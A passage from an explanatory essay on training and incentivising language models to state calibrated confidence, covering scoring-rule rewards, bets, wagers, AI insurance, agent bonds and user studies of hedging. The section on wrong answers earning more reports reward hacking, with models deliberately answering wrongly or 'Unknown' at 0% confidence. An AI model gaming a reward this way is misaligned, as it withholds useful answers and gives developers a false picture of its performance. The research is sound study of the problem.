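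The shape of the reward may explain part of this loss. With right-or-wrong grading, raising the chance $p$ of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the average reward. With the new reward, the average is $p^2$, so the same improvement adds only 0.03, while going from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Improving on questions the model mostly gets wrong therefore raises its reward less.

In Lee and Lee's own method, the model rates its reasoning as well as its answer. The method lowers the reward for a wrong answer if the model rated its reasoning highly, and for a right answer if the two ratings differ. This reduced the Llama model's accuracy loss to 2.8 points and its calibration error on unfamiliar tasks to 0.19.

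The Brier score can also train a model without reinforcement learning. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, let a model answer and then look at the probability it assigns to each number from 0 to 100 as its stated confidence. If $w_i$ is the probability of writing $i$%, the loss that training tries to reduce is:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

After training on HotpotQA, calibration error on that dataset fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama model and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen. On four other datasets, the average error fell from 0.23 to 0.13 for Llama, from 0.38 to 0.21 for Ministral, and from 0.31 to 0.25 for Qwen. The models had trained only on percentages, but they also became better at choosing between "high", "medium" and "low" confidence. So this kind of training may also improve confidence expressed in words,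 although three labels are much simpler than the hedges people use in conversation.

### When a wrong answer earns more

A proper scoring rule can encourage deliberately wrong answers if it also influences which answer the model gives. Suppose the Brier score is the whole reward. If the model gives an answer with a 60% chance of being right and states 60% confidence, its average penalty is 0.24. If it instead gives an answer it knows is wrong and states 0% confidence, the statement is perfectly calibrated and the penalty is zero, which is the best possible score.

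Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards can't be exploited in this way. Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence $q$, and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. A reward meets their standard if:

- $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises as stated confidence goes up.
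- Stating the true probability gives the best average reward.
- That best average never falls as the answer becomes more likely to be right.

They prove that these requirements come down to three conditions:

$$\frac{f'(q)}{q-1} = \frac{g'(q)}{q} = h(q), \qquad h(q) \le 0, \qquad f(0) \ge g(0)$$

The last condition uses the values that $f$ and $g$ approach as confidence goes to zero. The equality on the left makes the true probability the best confidence to report. The sign of $h$ ensures that higher confidence raises the reward for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones. If $h$ is strictly negative, any misstatement of the probability lowers the average reward.

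The last condition rules out deliberate mistakes. When the model reports $p$ accurately, a small increase in $p$ changes the average reward at a rate of $f(p) - g(p)$. Training therefore favors better answers as long as a right answer never earns less than a wrong one at the same stated confidence. The gap between the two is smallest at 0%, so we only need to check there. Damani and colleagues' reward just meets the condition, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at 0% confidence. The Brier score alone fails it, because a right answer at 0% earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0.

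Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards. On a version of HotpotQA with some of the source paragraphs missing, the results were:

| Reward if right | Reward if wrong | A deliberate mistake pays if the chance of being right is | Accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | $0$ | Never | 62.7%, 42.5%, 21.0% |
| $1-(1-q)^2$ | $-q^2$ | Never | 63.2%, 41.8%, 20.3% |
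| $1-2(1-q)^2$ | $-2q^2$ | Below 50% | 53.0%, 23.2%, 9.6% |
| $1+\ln q$ | $\ln(1-q)$ | Below about 65% | 20.2%, 6.2%, 2.0% |
| $-(1-q)^2$ | $-q^2$ | Below 100% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| $\ln q$ | $\ln(1-q)$ | Below 100% | 0%, 0%, 0% |

The pure Brier and logarithmic scores, in the last two rows, produced accuracies near zero on every dataset the researchers tried. With the weight of the Brier score doubled, as in the third row, the model kept 84% of its accuracy on easy questions but only 46% on hard ones, where a sincere attempt was less likely to earn a reward. In some cases it gave up and wrote "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

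Models don't always learn the exploit during training. With the doubled Brier score, accuracy hardly changed on one set of math problems, even though the model answered only about a third of the hard ones correctly. On another set, accuracy fell to almost zero. A developer who tested such a reward only on the first set would have no warning that accuracy could collapse on the second.

A model that answers "Unknown" with 0% confidence isn't being deceptive, since it warns the reader not to rely on the answer. But it withholds answers that would often have been right, much like the accurate but unhelpful messages that can persist under a penalty on the whole record. A developer who measured only calibration would see a near-perfect result.

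Limiting the range of confidence a model can state can make the logarithmic score safe. Tan and colleagues also tested a version with a smaller weight on the logarithm, which a model can exploit only when its chance of being right is below about 1.3%. Accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training.

Among rewards that can't be exploited, developers can choose one that penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. For a stated confidence $q$, one reward from Tan and colleagues gives $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is 60%, stating 80% lowers the average reward by 0.077, and stating 40% lowers it by 0.038. With Damani and colleagues' reward, both lower it by 0.04. In theory, a model does best under either reward by stating exactly 60%, but training is imperfect, and the models tended to err more in the direction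 with the smaller penalty. A developer worried about overconfident medical advice could therefore use Tan and colleagues' reward.

### Penalties with a threshold

A reward can also encourage models to decline doubtful questions. Kalai and colleagues use a penalty that depends on a threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. Answering is better than declining if:

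$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

This is true exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

How confident a model should be before answering depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty for mistakes in each test question, which they call an open rubric. A model that is unsure can then guess when mistakes carry no penalty and decline when they do. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the safeguard that compared two answers raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.46 to 0.55. With no penalty, the safeguard picked the better of the two answers instead of declining, and the score rose from 0.71 to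 0.73.

All four models in this test declined more often when the stated penalty was higher, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, each model scored below zero without the safeguard and would have scored higher by declining every question. The penalties were only text in a prompt, and ignoring them had no consequences for the models. Models have to be trained to follow such instructions.

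In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to train a small Qwen model to decline questions according to a threshold stated in the prompt. They varied the threshold randomly between prompts and included the matching penalty in the reward. But the model declined about as often whatever the threshold was, and it declined too often even at a threshold of zero, where it should always have answered.

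They instead had the model state a confidence $q$ and let software apply the threshold, using the answer if $q$ is at least $t$ and withholding it otherwise. They then averaged the reward over all thresholds. To put the thresholds on a common scale, they gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $2t-1$ for declining. At a threshold of 0.75, declining earns 0.5, so answering still has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

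If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the software uses the answer for a share $q$ of them and withholds it for the rest. The average reward for a right answer is:

$$q + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2q - q^2 = 1-(1-q)^2$$

For a wrong answer it is:

$$-q + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = -q^2$$

This is the same reward that Damani and colleagues obtained by adding the Brier score to a point for being right.

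The derivation also shows intuitively why the rule is proper. We can think of each threshold as a reader with a different tolerance for mistakes. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being correct. If the model writes "90%", readers who require 80% will use an answer they should have ignored. If it writes "30%", readers who require only 40% will ignore an answer they should have used. Every reader makes the right decision only if the model writes "60%".

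Weighting the thresholds differently produces different rules. Wu and colleagues emphasize very low and very high thresholds, which produces a rule similar to the logarithmic score. Tan and colleagues prove that any such weighting gives a reward that a model can't exploit by making deliberate mistakes. They also show that every reward meeting their conditions is equivalent to a weighting of this kind, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers.

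Wu and colleagues trained a small model only on math problems. Its calibration error on SimpleQA was similar to those of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. A model can therefore learn to express accurate confidence without first learning more facts.

### When the rewards stop

After training, a model is no longer rewarded for accurately stating its confidence, but if its weights stay fixed, it will keep using the rule it learned. However, several rules could have earned the same reward on the training questions, and they may give very different confidence levels on other questions.

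To investigate which rule models learn, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to pick the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics. Before training, the models' written estimates had almost no correlation with their real chances (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the researchers used a probe to read the later estimates from the models' activations.

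They also measured output consistency, meaning how strongly a model favors one option over the others, right or wrong. If a model gives a wrong option a 97% probability and each of the other three options 1%, its chance of being right is 1%, but its consistency is 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. A confidence estimate for this answer should be very low if it tracks accuracy but high if it tracks consistency.

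The trained estimates tracked accuracy more closely than consistency only near the training data. On new kinds of arithmetic problems, which closely resembled the training problems, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics outside its training, the correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model never estimated its chance of being correct at less than 25%, the rate for blind guessing, although its real chance on many questions was close to zero.

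When models trained on arithmetic answered questions about science or medicine, their confidence also switched to tracking consistency. Across all the test questions, the further a question was in meaning from the training questions, the more closely confidence followed consistency. Models learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy only later.

Yax and colleagues compare these two abilities to first-person and third-person knowledge. A model can detect how strongly it favors an answer on any subject, because that depends on its own state. It can learn how often such answers are right only from its results on similar questions, as an outside observer could. Because a model may favor a wrong answer as strongly as a right one, Yax and colleagues suspect that it can't detect some confident errors from its own state alone.

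If written confidence behaves in the same way, training produces two kinds of honesty. "90%" means that the answer is probably right on familiar subjects, but on unfamiliar ones it means something closer to "I would give this answer again", which is faithful but may not be calibrated. Readers can't tell from the number which meaning applies. This could also partly explain why Damani and colleagues' model had so much more calibration error on unfamiliar tasks, but the two experiments differ too much to establish that. Yax and colleagues used a probe instead of written numbers, didn't use reinforcement learning, and tested only multiple-choice questions answered without written reasoning.

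Training is therefore only loosely analogous to natural selection. When conditions change, selection continues to act, so animals that signal badly in the new conditions tend to leave fewer descendants. A language model's rule stays the same until someone retrains it. A bird's penalty can also come from the rivals or mates that respond to its signal, while a model's training penalty comes from an answer key and a reward that the developer chose. If that reward favors confident wording, the harm users suffer from the resulting mistakes doesn't automatically correct it.

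Retraining can also make a model's stated confidence less accurate. Training Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with a right-or-wrong reward raised its calibration error on unfamiliar tasks from 0.40 to 0.46. A developer who trains a model to state accurate confidence and then returns to that kind of reward could lose some of the benefit. Even training that only adds knowledge could make stated confidence inaccurate, since a "40%" that was once accurate becomes too low when the model has learned the subject.

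*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) addresses this problem by training a small add-on to state confidence for earlier versions of a model and applying it to later ones. An add-on trained on a single version may rely on quirks that disappear in the next, so the method trains on several versions and uses several answers to each question.

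## Tying stated confidence to money, bonds and warranties

Training penalties stop when a developer releases a model, but a bond or warranty could still make someone pay for a false "90%" afterwards. Any such scheme has to specify who pays, what they pay and who decides that an answer was wrong.

### Bets in play money

One approach is to have a model bet on an answer instead of describing its confidence. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) had three models (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max) predict whether each of six other models would answer 100 math and logic questions correctly. In one condition, they only predicted "yes" or "no". In the other, they also started with a million units of a fictional currency, LLMCoin, and bet between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction. They won the amount of the bet if they were right and lost it if they were wrong. In both conditions,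 the models saw their results after each round of 25 questions.

| Size of bet (coins) | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 99% |

Only two of the 170 largest bets lost. Overall accuracy was 81.5% with bets and 79.1% without, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (p = .089).

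Todasco never asked the comparison group how sure it was, so the study can't show that the stake produced the signal. Asking for a number without a stake might have worked as well. A third group that rated its confidence from 0 to 100 without betting coins would have separated the two explanations. An answer key decided which bets won. The coins existed only in the conversation, so nobody lost anything of value.

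The link between bet size and accuracy may also be weaker than it looks. The models' average balance grew from 1 million coins to 4.3 million before the last round, while their accuracy rose from 75% to 87%. Later bets could be larger and were more often right, which could link size to accuracy even if a model never varied its bets within a round. This can't fully explain the 99%, but it may have widened the gap between small and large bets. The models were also judging other models' answers rather than their own. When betting, they were right 91% of the time about three recent models and 72% of the time about three older ones, so an outsider who knew the six models' records could have placed many of the same bets.

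### What the size of a bet reveals

If a prediction has probability $p$ of being right, a bet of $s$ at even odds gains $(2p-1)s$ on average. A risk-neutral bettor, who cares only about average winnings, should therefore bet the maximum whenever $p$ is above one half, whether it is 51% or 99%. In Todasco's first round, the models had a million coins to spread over 150 predictions. A risk-neutral bettor would have put close to the maximum on the ten surest predictions and one coin on each of the rest.

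A bettor who wants wealth to grow steadily reveals more. *KellyBench* (2026) explains that John Kelly solved this problem in 1956 by showing that maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth also produces the fastest long-run growth. At even odds, a Kelly bettor chooses the fraction $f$ of their wealth that maximizes:

$$p\ln(1+f) + (1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

The best fraction of wealth to bet on a prediction is $f = 2p-1$, where $p$ is the chance that the prediction is right. A bettor who follows this rule stakes 20% of their wealth on a prediction with a 60% chance and 80% on one with a 90% chance, so a reader who sees the fraction can work out $p$.

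To infer a bettor's confidence from the size of a bet, the reader also has to know which rule the bettor follows. *KellyBench* mentions the horse-race gambler Bill Benter, who staked only part of the Kelly amount because his estimates might be wrong. At even odds, a bet of 20% of the bankroll implies 60% confidence if the bettor stakes the full Kelly amount, but 70% if the bettor stakes half of it.

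Benter's caution was sensible. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) points out that the Kelly rule treats a forecaster's disagreement with the market as a true advantage, and can lead to bets that are far too large when the forecaster is mistaken. Suppose a bettor at even odds has a 60% chance of being right but believes it is 75%. Under the Kelly rule, they would stake half their wealth on each bet instead of a fifth, and in the long run their wealth would shrink by about 3% per bet instead of growing by about 2%.

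*DualStake* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used even-odds bets as a training reward for models that search for information before answering. A right answer earns the stated confidence and a wrong one loses it, so a model does best on average by stating 100% or 0%. The method limits this effect by treating any confidence above 90% as 90% and any below 10% as 10%, but a model with a 60% chance of being right still does best by claiming at least 90%. The method reduced a small Qwen model's average calibration error from 0.52 after ordinary training to 0.18, about the same as the 0.19 from Damani and colleagues' reward. Training may not have pushed the model all the way to the strategy that earns the most reward.

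### Wagers between models

When several models answer the same question, wagers can show which ones to trust. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) studies systems in which each model submits a probability and a wager. The system averages the probabilities, giving more weight to models that wager more. Once the outcome is known, it scores each probability and pays the better forecasters at the expense of the worse ones.

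In an older design, a model that wagers $w$ and scores $s$ receives $w(s-\bar{s})$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average score of all the models, weighted by their wagers. Suppose two models wager $10 each on whether an answer is right, one stating 90% and the other 60%, and the score is 1 minus the squared error. If the answer is right, they score 0.99 and 0.84, and the first wins $0.75 from the second. If the answer is wrong, they score 0.19 and 0.64, and the first loses $2.25 to the second.

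A model that expects to beat the average should wager as much as the rules allow, and any other model should wager nothing. To get more informative wagers, Luo and colleagues compare each model only with the others and add a charge that grows with the square of the wager. If $b$ is the others' score and $c$ sets the size of the charge, the payout is:

$$w\,(s - b - c\,w)$$

A model that expects to beat the others by $A$ does best by wagering $A/(2c)$. If $c$ is 0.01, it should wager $5 when it expects an advantage of 0.1 and $10 when it expects an advantage of 0.2. Because the score comes from a proper scoring rule, the model does best by reporting its true probability, whatever it wagers.

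The wager therefore measures how much a model expects to outperform its rivals, not how likely its answer is to be right. A model that is 99% sure of the capital of France has no reason to wager if its rivals are equally sure. But a model with private evidence that an outcome has about a 50% chance should wager heavily on that forecast.

Luo and colleagues tested this second case with simulated forecasts. They gave evidence to one of four copies of a model, and the evidence often made its forecast less extreme. Giving more weight to confident copies put about 44 percentage points of probability on the wrong outcomes, compared with 33 for a simple average and 9 for weighting by wagers. With twelve copies, the figure for wagers rose to 24.

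These wagers were made in points, and known answers decided who won. In a real system, the models' owners would bear the losses. The experiments used open models with at most 9 billion parameters, and small networks trained on the models' activations chose the wagers, so the results don't show that a chatbot could choose a good wager in writing. The system can also pay out more than it collects, so its operator may have to cover a loss up to a fixed limit.

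### Trading with real money

Prediction markets add real losses and an outside judge of the outcome. On exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, as determined under the exchange's rules. In *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, traded with real accounts of $10,000. Between January 12 and March 9, 2026, all six lost money on Kalshi, from 16.0% to 30.8% of their starting balance. On Polymarket, where live trading began in February, they lost 1.1% on average. The models had access to their balances, but the people who funded the accounts bore the losses.

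A trade reveals less than a stated probability. Someone who buys a contract at 20 cents presumably puts the chance above 20%, but could put it at 25% or 90%. A model whose probability matches the market price has no expected profit from trading, however well calibrated it is. To make money, a model needs information that the other traders have missed. These losses therefore don't by themselves show that the models' probabilities were miscalibrated.

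A model's forecasts can also be reasonable overall but overconfident on the bets selected from them. *JockeyBench* (2026) had nine models forecast horse races. In their direct forecasts, seven of the nine underestimated how often their top picks would win. But a Kelly bettor bets only on horses that the model rates more highly than the odds imply, and on these bets all nine models' probabilities were much too high. GLM-5.3-Flash gave its selected horses an average chance of 16.8%, and 5.2% of them won. Many of the horses selected this way are ones the model has overrated. A company that staked money only where its model was surer than everyone else could end up betting on the model's mistakes in the same way.

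### Proof before the sale and promises after it

Sellers can sometimes prove how good a product is before anyone buys it. In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that a seller who can stay silent but can't lie may reveal its quality even if it would prefer not to. Suppose five developers have chatbots that are right 95%, 85%, 75%, 65% and 55% of the time, and each can publish an audit that proves its figure. If all of them stay silent, customers expect the average, 75%, so the best two publish. The remaining three average 65%, so the developer at 75% publishes, and then the one at 65% does too. Customers can infer that the last silent developer is the worst.

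The argument works only if customers notice the omission and think less of the product because of it. None of the nine model releases that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed included a calibration result, which suggests that developers don't expect to lose customers by leaving it out.

An audit can verify a track record, but it can't prove that a particular new answer is right. If a developer could prove that, the user wouldn't need a statement of confidence. The developer can instead offer a warranty, which Grossman also analyzed. Warranties work when buyers can't judge quality in advance but can prove a failure later.

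Suppose a chatbot marks some answers "covered", and the developer pays $100 if a covered answer is wrong. This payment works like the penalty for a wrong "I'm sure". If the label brings in $10 of extra business, users can infer that a covered answer is at least 90% likely to be right. A warranty also compensates users for mistakes, and its price can indicate how often the developer expects to pay. A developer that charges $5 for $100 of cover loses money if more than one in twenty covered answers leads to a payment.

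A warranty that fully covers users' losses also gives them less reason to check an answer before acting on it, and a dishonest user could look for questions that the chatbot tends to get wrong to collect payouts.

### Guarantees and insurance on sale

Companies already sell protection against AI mistakes. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes policies from Munich Re, Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). The software company Intercom offers a guarantee on Fin, its customer-service agent. Cowbell's policy goes on sale on January 1, 2027, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026).

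| Scheme | Who loses money | Limit | What leads to a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | The insurer | Set by contract | Accuracy falls below an agreed target |
| Armilla | Its insurance backers | $25 million per customer | Poor performance, inaccuracy or regulatory violations |
| AIUC | The insurer | $50 million per customer | An AI agent causes harm |
| Fin guarantee | Intercom | $1 million | Fin resolves fewer than 65% of conversations |
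| Cowbell (from 2027) | The insurer | Set by contract | Incidents that include inaccurate or unsafe output |

An insurer normally assesses a claim before paying, and the customer can dispute its decision in court or arbitration. Intercom has a separate refund offer that leaves the decision to the customer. Under its *Fin Guarantee* (2025), new customers who have used Fin in at least 250 paid conversations can get back what they spent on it in the first 90 days, up to $1 million, without giving a reason.

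None of these payments depends on how confident an answer sounded. The target in an aiSure policy comes closest to stated confidence, but it applies to the whole system, like Model A's "60%" on every answer. Fin's guarantee is based on resolved conversations, and a customer can leave satisfied with a wrong answer. These schemes reward companies for making fewer mistakes, but give them little direct reason to hedge doubtful answers.

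Insurance can weaken that reward, because it moves the loss away from the company that made the mistake. Premiums can restore the reward if they rise with the risk. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC planned to audit AI agents by trying to make them fail, and to set prices according to how safe the agents were. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs says it was the first to go live with a policy backed by AIUC's standard.

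CSIS reports that insurers generally can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. It also cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage instead of pushing customers to improve their security.

Many insurers are avoiding AI risk. According to CSIS, US state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. A smaller group of companies is moving to cover it. Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) reported in December that the cyber insurer Coalition had added terms that explicitly cover AI. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a startup that raised $10 million and plans to monitor companies' AI agents, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money.

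### Bonds for AI agents

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme that works more like a bond than like insurance. Before its AI agent acts, a provider publishes promises, such as "this assistant will email only people on this list", and deposits money on a blockchain, a shared record that the provider can't alter. Software logs the agent's actions. A user who suspects a broken promise files a claim and puts up a smaller sum, which they lose if the claim fails. An independent verifier checks the log, and the user is paid from the deposit if the agent broke the promise. The user also wins if the provider doesn't hand over a valid log within three days.

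Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues built the system as a research prototype and tested it with 16 claims on a public blockchain. In simulated tasks, it detected 63.6% of the runs in which agents broke rules, or 79.8% when the agents recorded approvals in a structured form. It also reported violations where there were none, at rates of 6.7% and 7.4%.

False alarms at that rate would matter if real violations were rare. Suppose 10 sessions in 1,000 contain a violation and users file claims about all 1,000. With the better records, the system would catch about 8 violations and wrongly report about 73 others, so nine in ten payments would go to users whose agents had kept their promises. The sum users put up is meant to discourage unfounded claims, but a user who expects false alarms might file one anyway.

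Under this scheme, the verifier can check only what appears in the log. The log records whom an assistant emailed, but not which television station first aired *To Serve and Protect*. To penalize false confidence, the verifier would need the right answer.

Other proposals use outside judges. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard in which a neutral account holds an agent's fee until the work passes an evaluation. If the agent has to handle the user's money, an underwriter can price the risk, require a deposit from the provider and repay the user after a covered failure. The paper tests the standard only in simulations. *Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes letting anyone challenge a result by staking money against it. The side that turned out to be wrong would lose its stake, and verifiers who judged wrongly would also face penalties.

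*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could instead deposit computing time and forfeit it if they break a contract, but leaves the details to future work. The computing time would normally belong to whoever runs the model, so the loss would fall on them rather than on the model.

### How large a stake has to be

None of these schemes puts a price on a stated probability, but it is possible to calculate what such a price would need to be. Suppose a provider states confidence $q$ in an answer whose true chance of being right is $p$. It earns $k(2q-q^2)$ if the answer is right and pays $kq^2$ if it is wrong. This is Damani and colleagues' training reward with a dollar value $k$ attached, so on its own it favors the true probability. But the provider also gains $\beta q$ because users rely more on answers that sound surer. Its average gain is:

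$$k(2pq - q^2) + \beta q$$

This is highest when:

$$q = p + \frac{\beta}{2k}$$

If $\beta$ is $1 and $k$ is $5, the provider overstates its confidence by 10 percentage points, though the stated number can't go above 100%. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the provider gains an average of $2.40 by stating 60%, $2.45 by stating 70% and $2.40 by stating 80%.

| Stake $k$ for each $1 gained from full trust | Overstatement | What a 60% answer becomes | Answers reported as "100%" |
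|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50 points | 100% | 50% and above |
| $5 | 10 points | 70% | 90% and above |
| $10 | 5 points | 65% | 95% and above |
| $50 | 1 point | 61% | 99% and above |

Readers who know the size of the overstatement can subtract it, except at the top of the scale, as with Kartik's lying costs. If full trust in the answer to an everyday question is worth 10 cents to the provider, a $5 stake limits the overstatement to 1 percentage point. For a shopping assistant that earns a $50 commission when users trust its recommendation, the same limit requires a $2,500 stake.

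### When the stake stops working

Many answers never get checked, so the stake has to be larger, like the penalty in a random audit. If users check only one answer in twenty, limiting overstatement to 10 points takes a stake of $100 for each $1 gained from trust, instead of the $5 needed when every answer is checked. Paying experts to check a random sample can extend the scheme to some questions that users don't check. For questions that even experts can't settle, such as what would have happened if a patient had chosen another treatment, no stake can reward an accurate probability.

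Disputed verdicts cause a different distortion, because providers get paid for predicting the verdict rather than the truth. Suppose a judge reaches the wrong verdict 5% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong. An answer with a 90% chance of being right has an 86% chance of being judged right, so a provider with no other motive would state 86%. Readers can correct for a known error rate, but not for a judge who favors one side. Appeals such as those Shi and Joo propose may reduce errors, though few people would pay for an expert's time to contest a $5 payment.

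Providers may also dislike risk. A provider ends up $2kq$ better off when its answer is right than when it is wrong, so a cautious provider can reduce its risk by stating a lower number. Suppose a provider gains nothing from users' trust and values money as a Kelly bettor does. With a $5 stake on an answer that has a 60% chance of being right, it would state about 49% if it had only $10 and 59.9% if it had $1,000. Large companies therefore have little reason to understate their confidence when the stakes are small. For small providers, the scheme could pay in lottery tickets for a fixed prize instead of dollars. A provider that wants only to maximize its chance of winning the prize would then report the same number whatever its attitude to risk.

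Limited liability is more serious because it encourages providers to claim certainty. Suppose a provider faces the $5 stake but has only $2 to lose. Again leaving aside what it gains from trust, it would earn $1.80 on average by stating an accurate 60%. If it states 100% instead, it earns $5 when right and loses only $2 when wrong, for an average of $2.20. Stating 100% earns more than stating the accurate probability for every answer with more than a 40% chance of being right.

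Even a wealthy company can limit its liability by contract. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms from 2025 limit liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. A small provider could also close after a large loss and start again under another name. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) concludes that reputation does less to keep an AI agent honest when the agent can easily get a new identity and quickly rebuild trust.

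A deposit solves this problem only if it covers all the claims that could arrive together. In an example from Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, a provider deposits enough to pay for ten broken promises, and further claims wait until it adds more money. CSIS warns that a single fault in a widely used model could harm thousands of customers at once. Insurance can provide the missing money, but it also protects the provider from the penalties for exaggerating. If an insurer reimbursed 80% of the penalties and charged the same premium whatever confidence the provider stated, the provider would do best to state about 88% confidence in an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, even if it gained nothing from being trusted.

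Providers could also accept only easy questions. The payments in the stake calculation favor the provider on average, so whoever runs the scheme would probably charge a fee for each answer. With a $5 stake and $1 to gain from trust, a fee of $2.45 would make answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 60%, and a fee of $4.05 would raise that threshold to 80%. Providers that avoid hard questions would then look accurate to users. A refusal to stake money is still a useful warning if the provider was free to accept the question, and publishing the share of questions each provider accepts would make selective ones easier to spot.

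## How readers respond to expressed uncertainty

The size of the stake a provider needs depends on how much it gains when readers trust an answer, which in turn depends on how they respond to the wording. If all readers ignored the wording, a provider would gain nothing by falsely claiming 90% confidence, and an honest hedge wouldn't protect anyone.

### What a hedge does to reliance

In one experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable*, 25 people saw difficult questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of a reply from a fictional assistant called Marvin, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up. They relied on Marvin about 90% of the time when it expressed certainty or used a plain statement, such as "The answer is...", and about 10% of the time when it hedged. A plain statement can therefore lead users to rely on a model as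 much as "I'm certain" would, but a user who is misled can't point to an explicit claim of certainty.

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges on full answers. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge.

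| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Wish to use the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but..." | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with "It's not clear, but..." | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

The personal hedge made people more accurate and less willing to use the system. The impersonal hedge had no statistically significant effect on any of the three measures.

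Kim and colleagues hedged answers at random, so the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong. They seem to have worked as a general reminder to be careful. In the group with personal hedges, people reported searching the internet for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others, but they were right about equally often on both. Such a reminder is valuable when an AI is wrong half the time, but it would mostly waste readers' effort if the AI were right 95% of the time.

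Hedges can help readers more if they appear on incorrect answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings of an AI following a person's instructions to place puzzle pieces on a board. Most participants couldn't see the board and had to judge from the AI's message whether it had picked the right piece. With the original messages, they accepted 78% of the wrong moves and couldn't tell them from right ones. The researchers then added a precise description of each piece to the messages, and a hedge whenever the move was wrong. With these changes, participants accepted only 36% of the wrong moves but still accepted 74% of the right ones.

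That is a best case, because the researchers knew which moves were wrong. When they instead placed the hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, which barely predicted its errors (AUROC of about 0.55), people deferred to the hedges but did not make better decisions.

### What people think the model knows

A model's ordinary answers may not convey the useful information it has about its chance of being right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and estimate how likely each one was to be right. The models' internal confidence, calculated from token probabilities, distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. When people read the models' normal explanations, their estimates had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60.

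People trusted a language model's long explanations more than its short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". But longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues also generated explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They kept only the judgments where this wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better. This selection simulates a chatbot that words its answers according to its internal confidence, though no participant used one.

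### Explanations, percentages and similar cases

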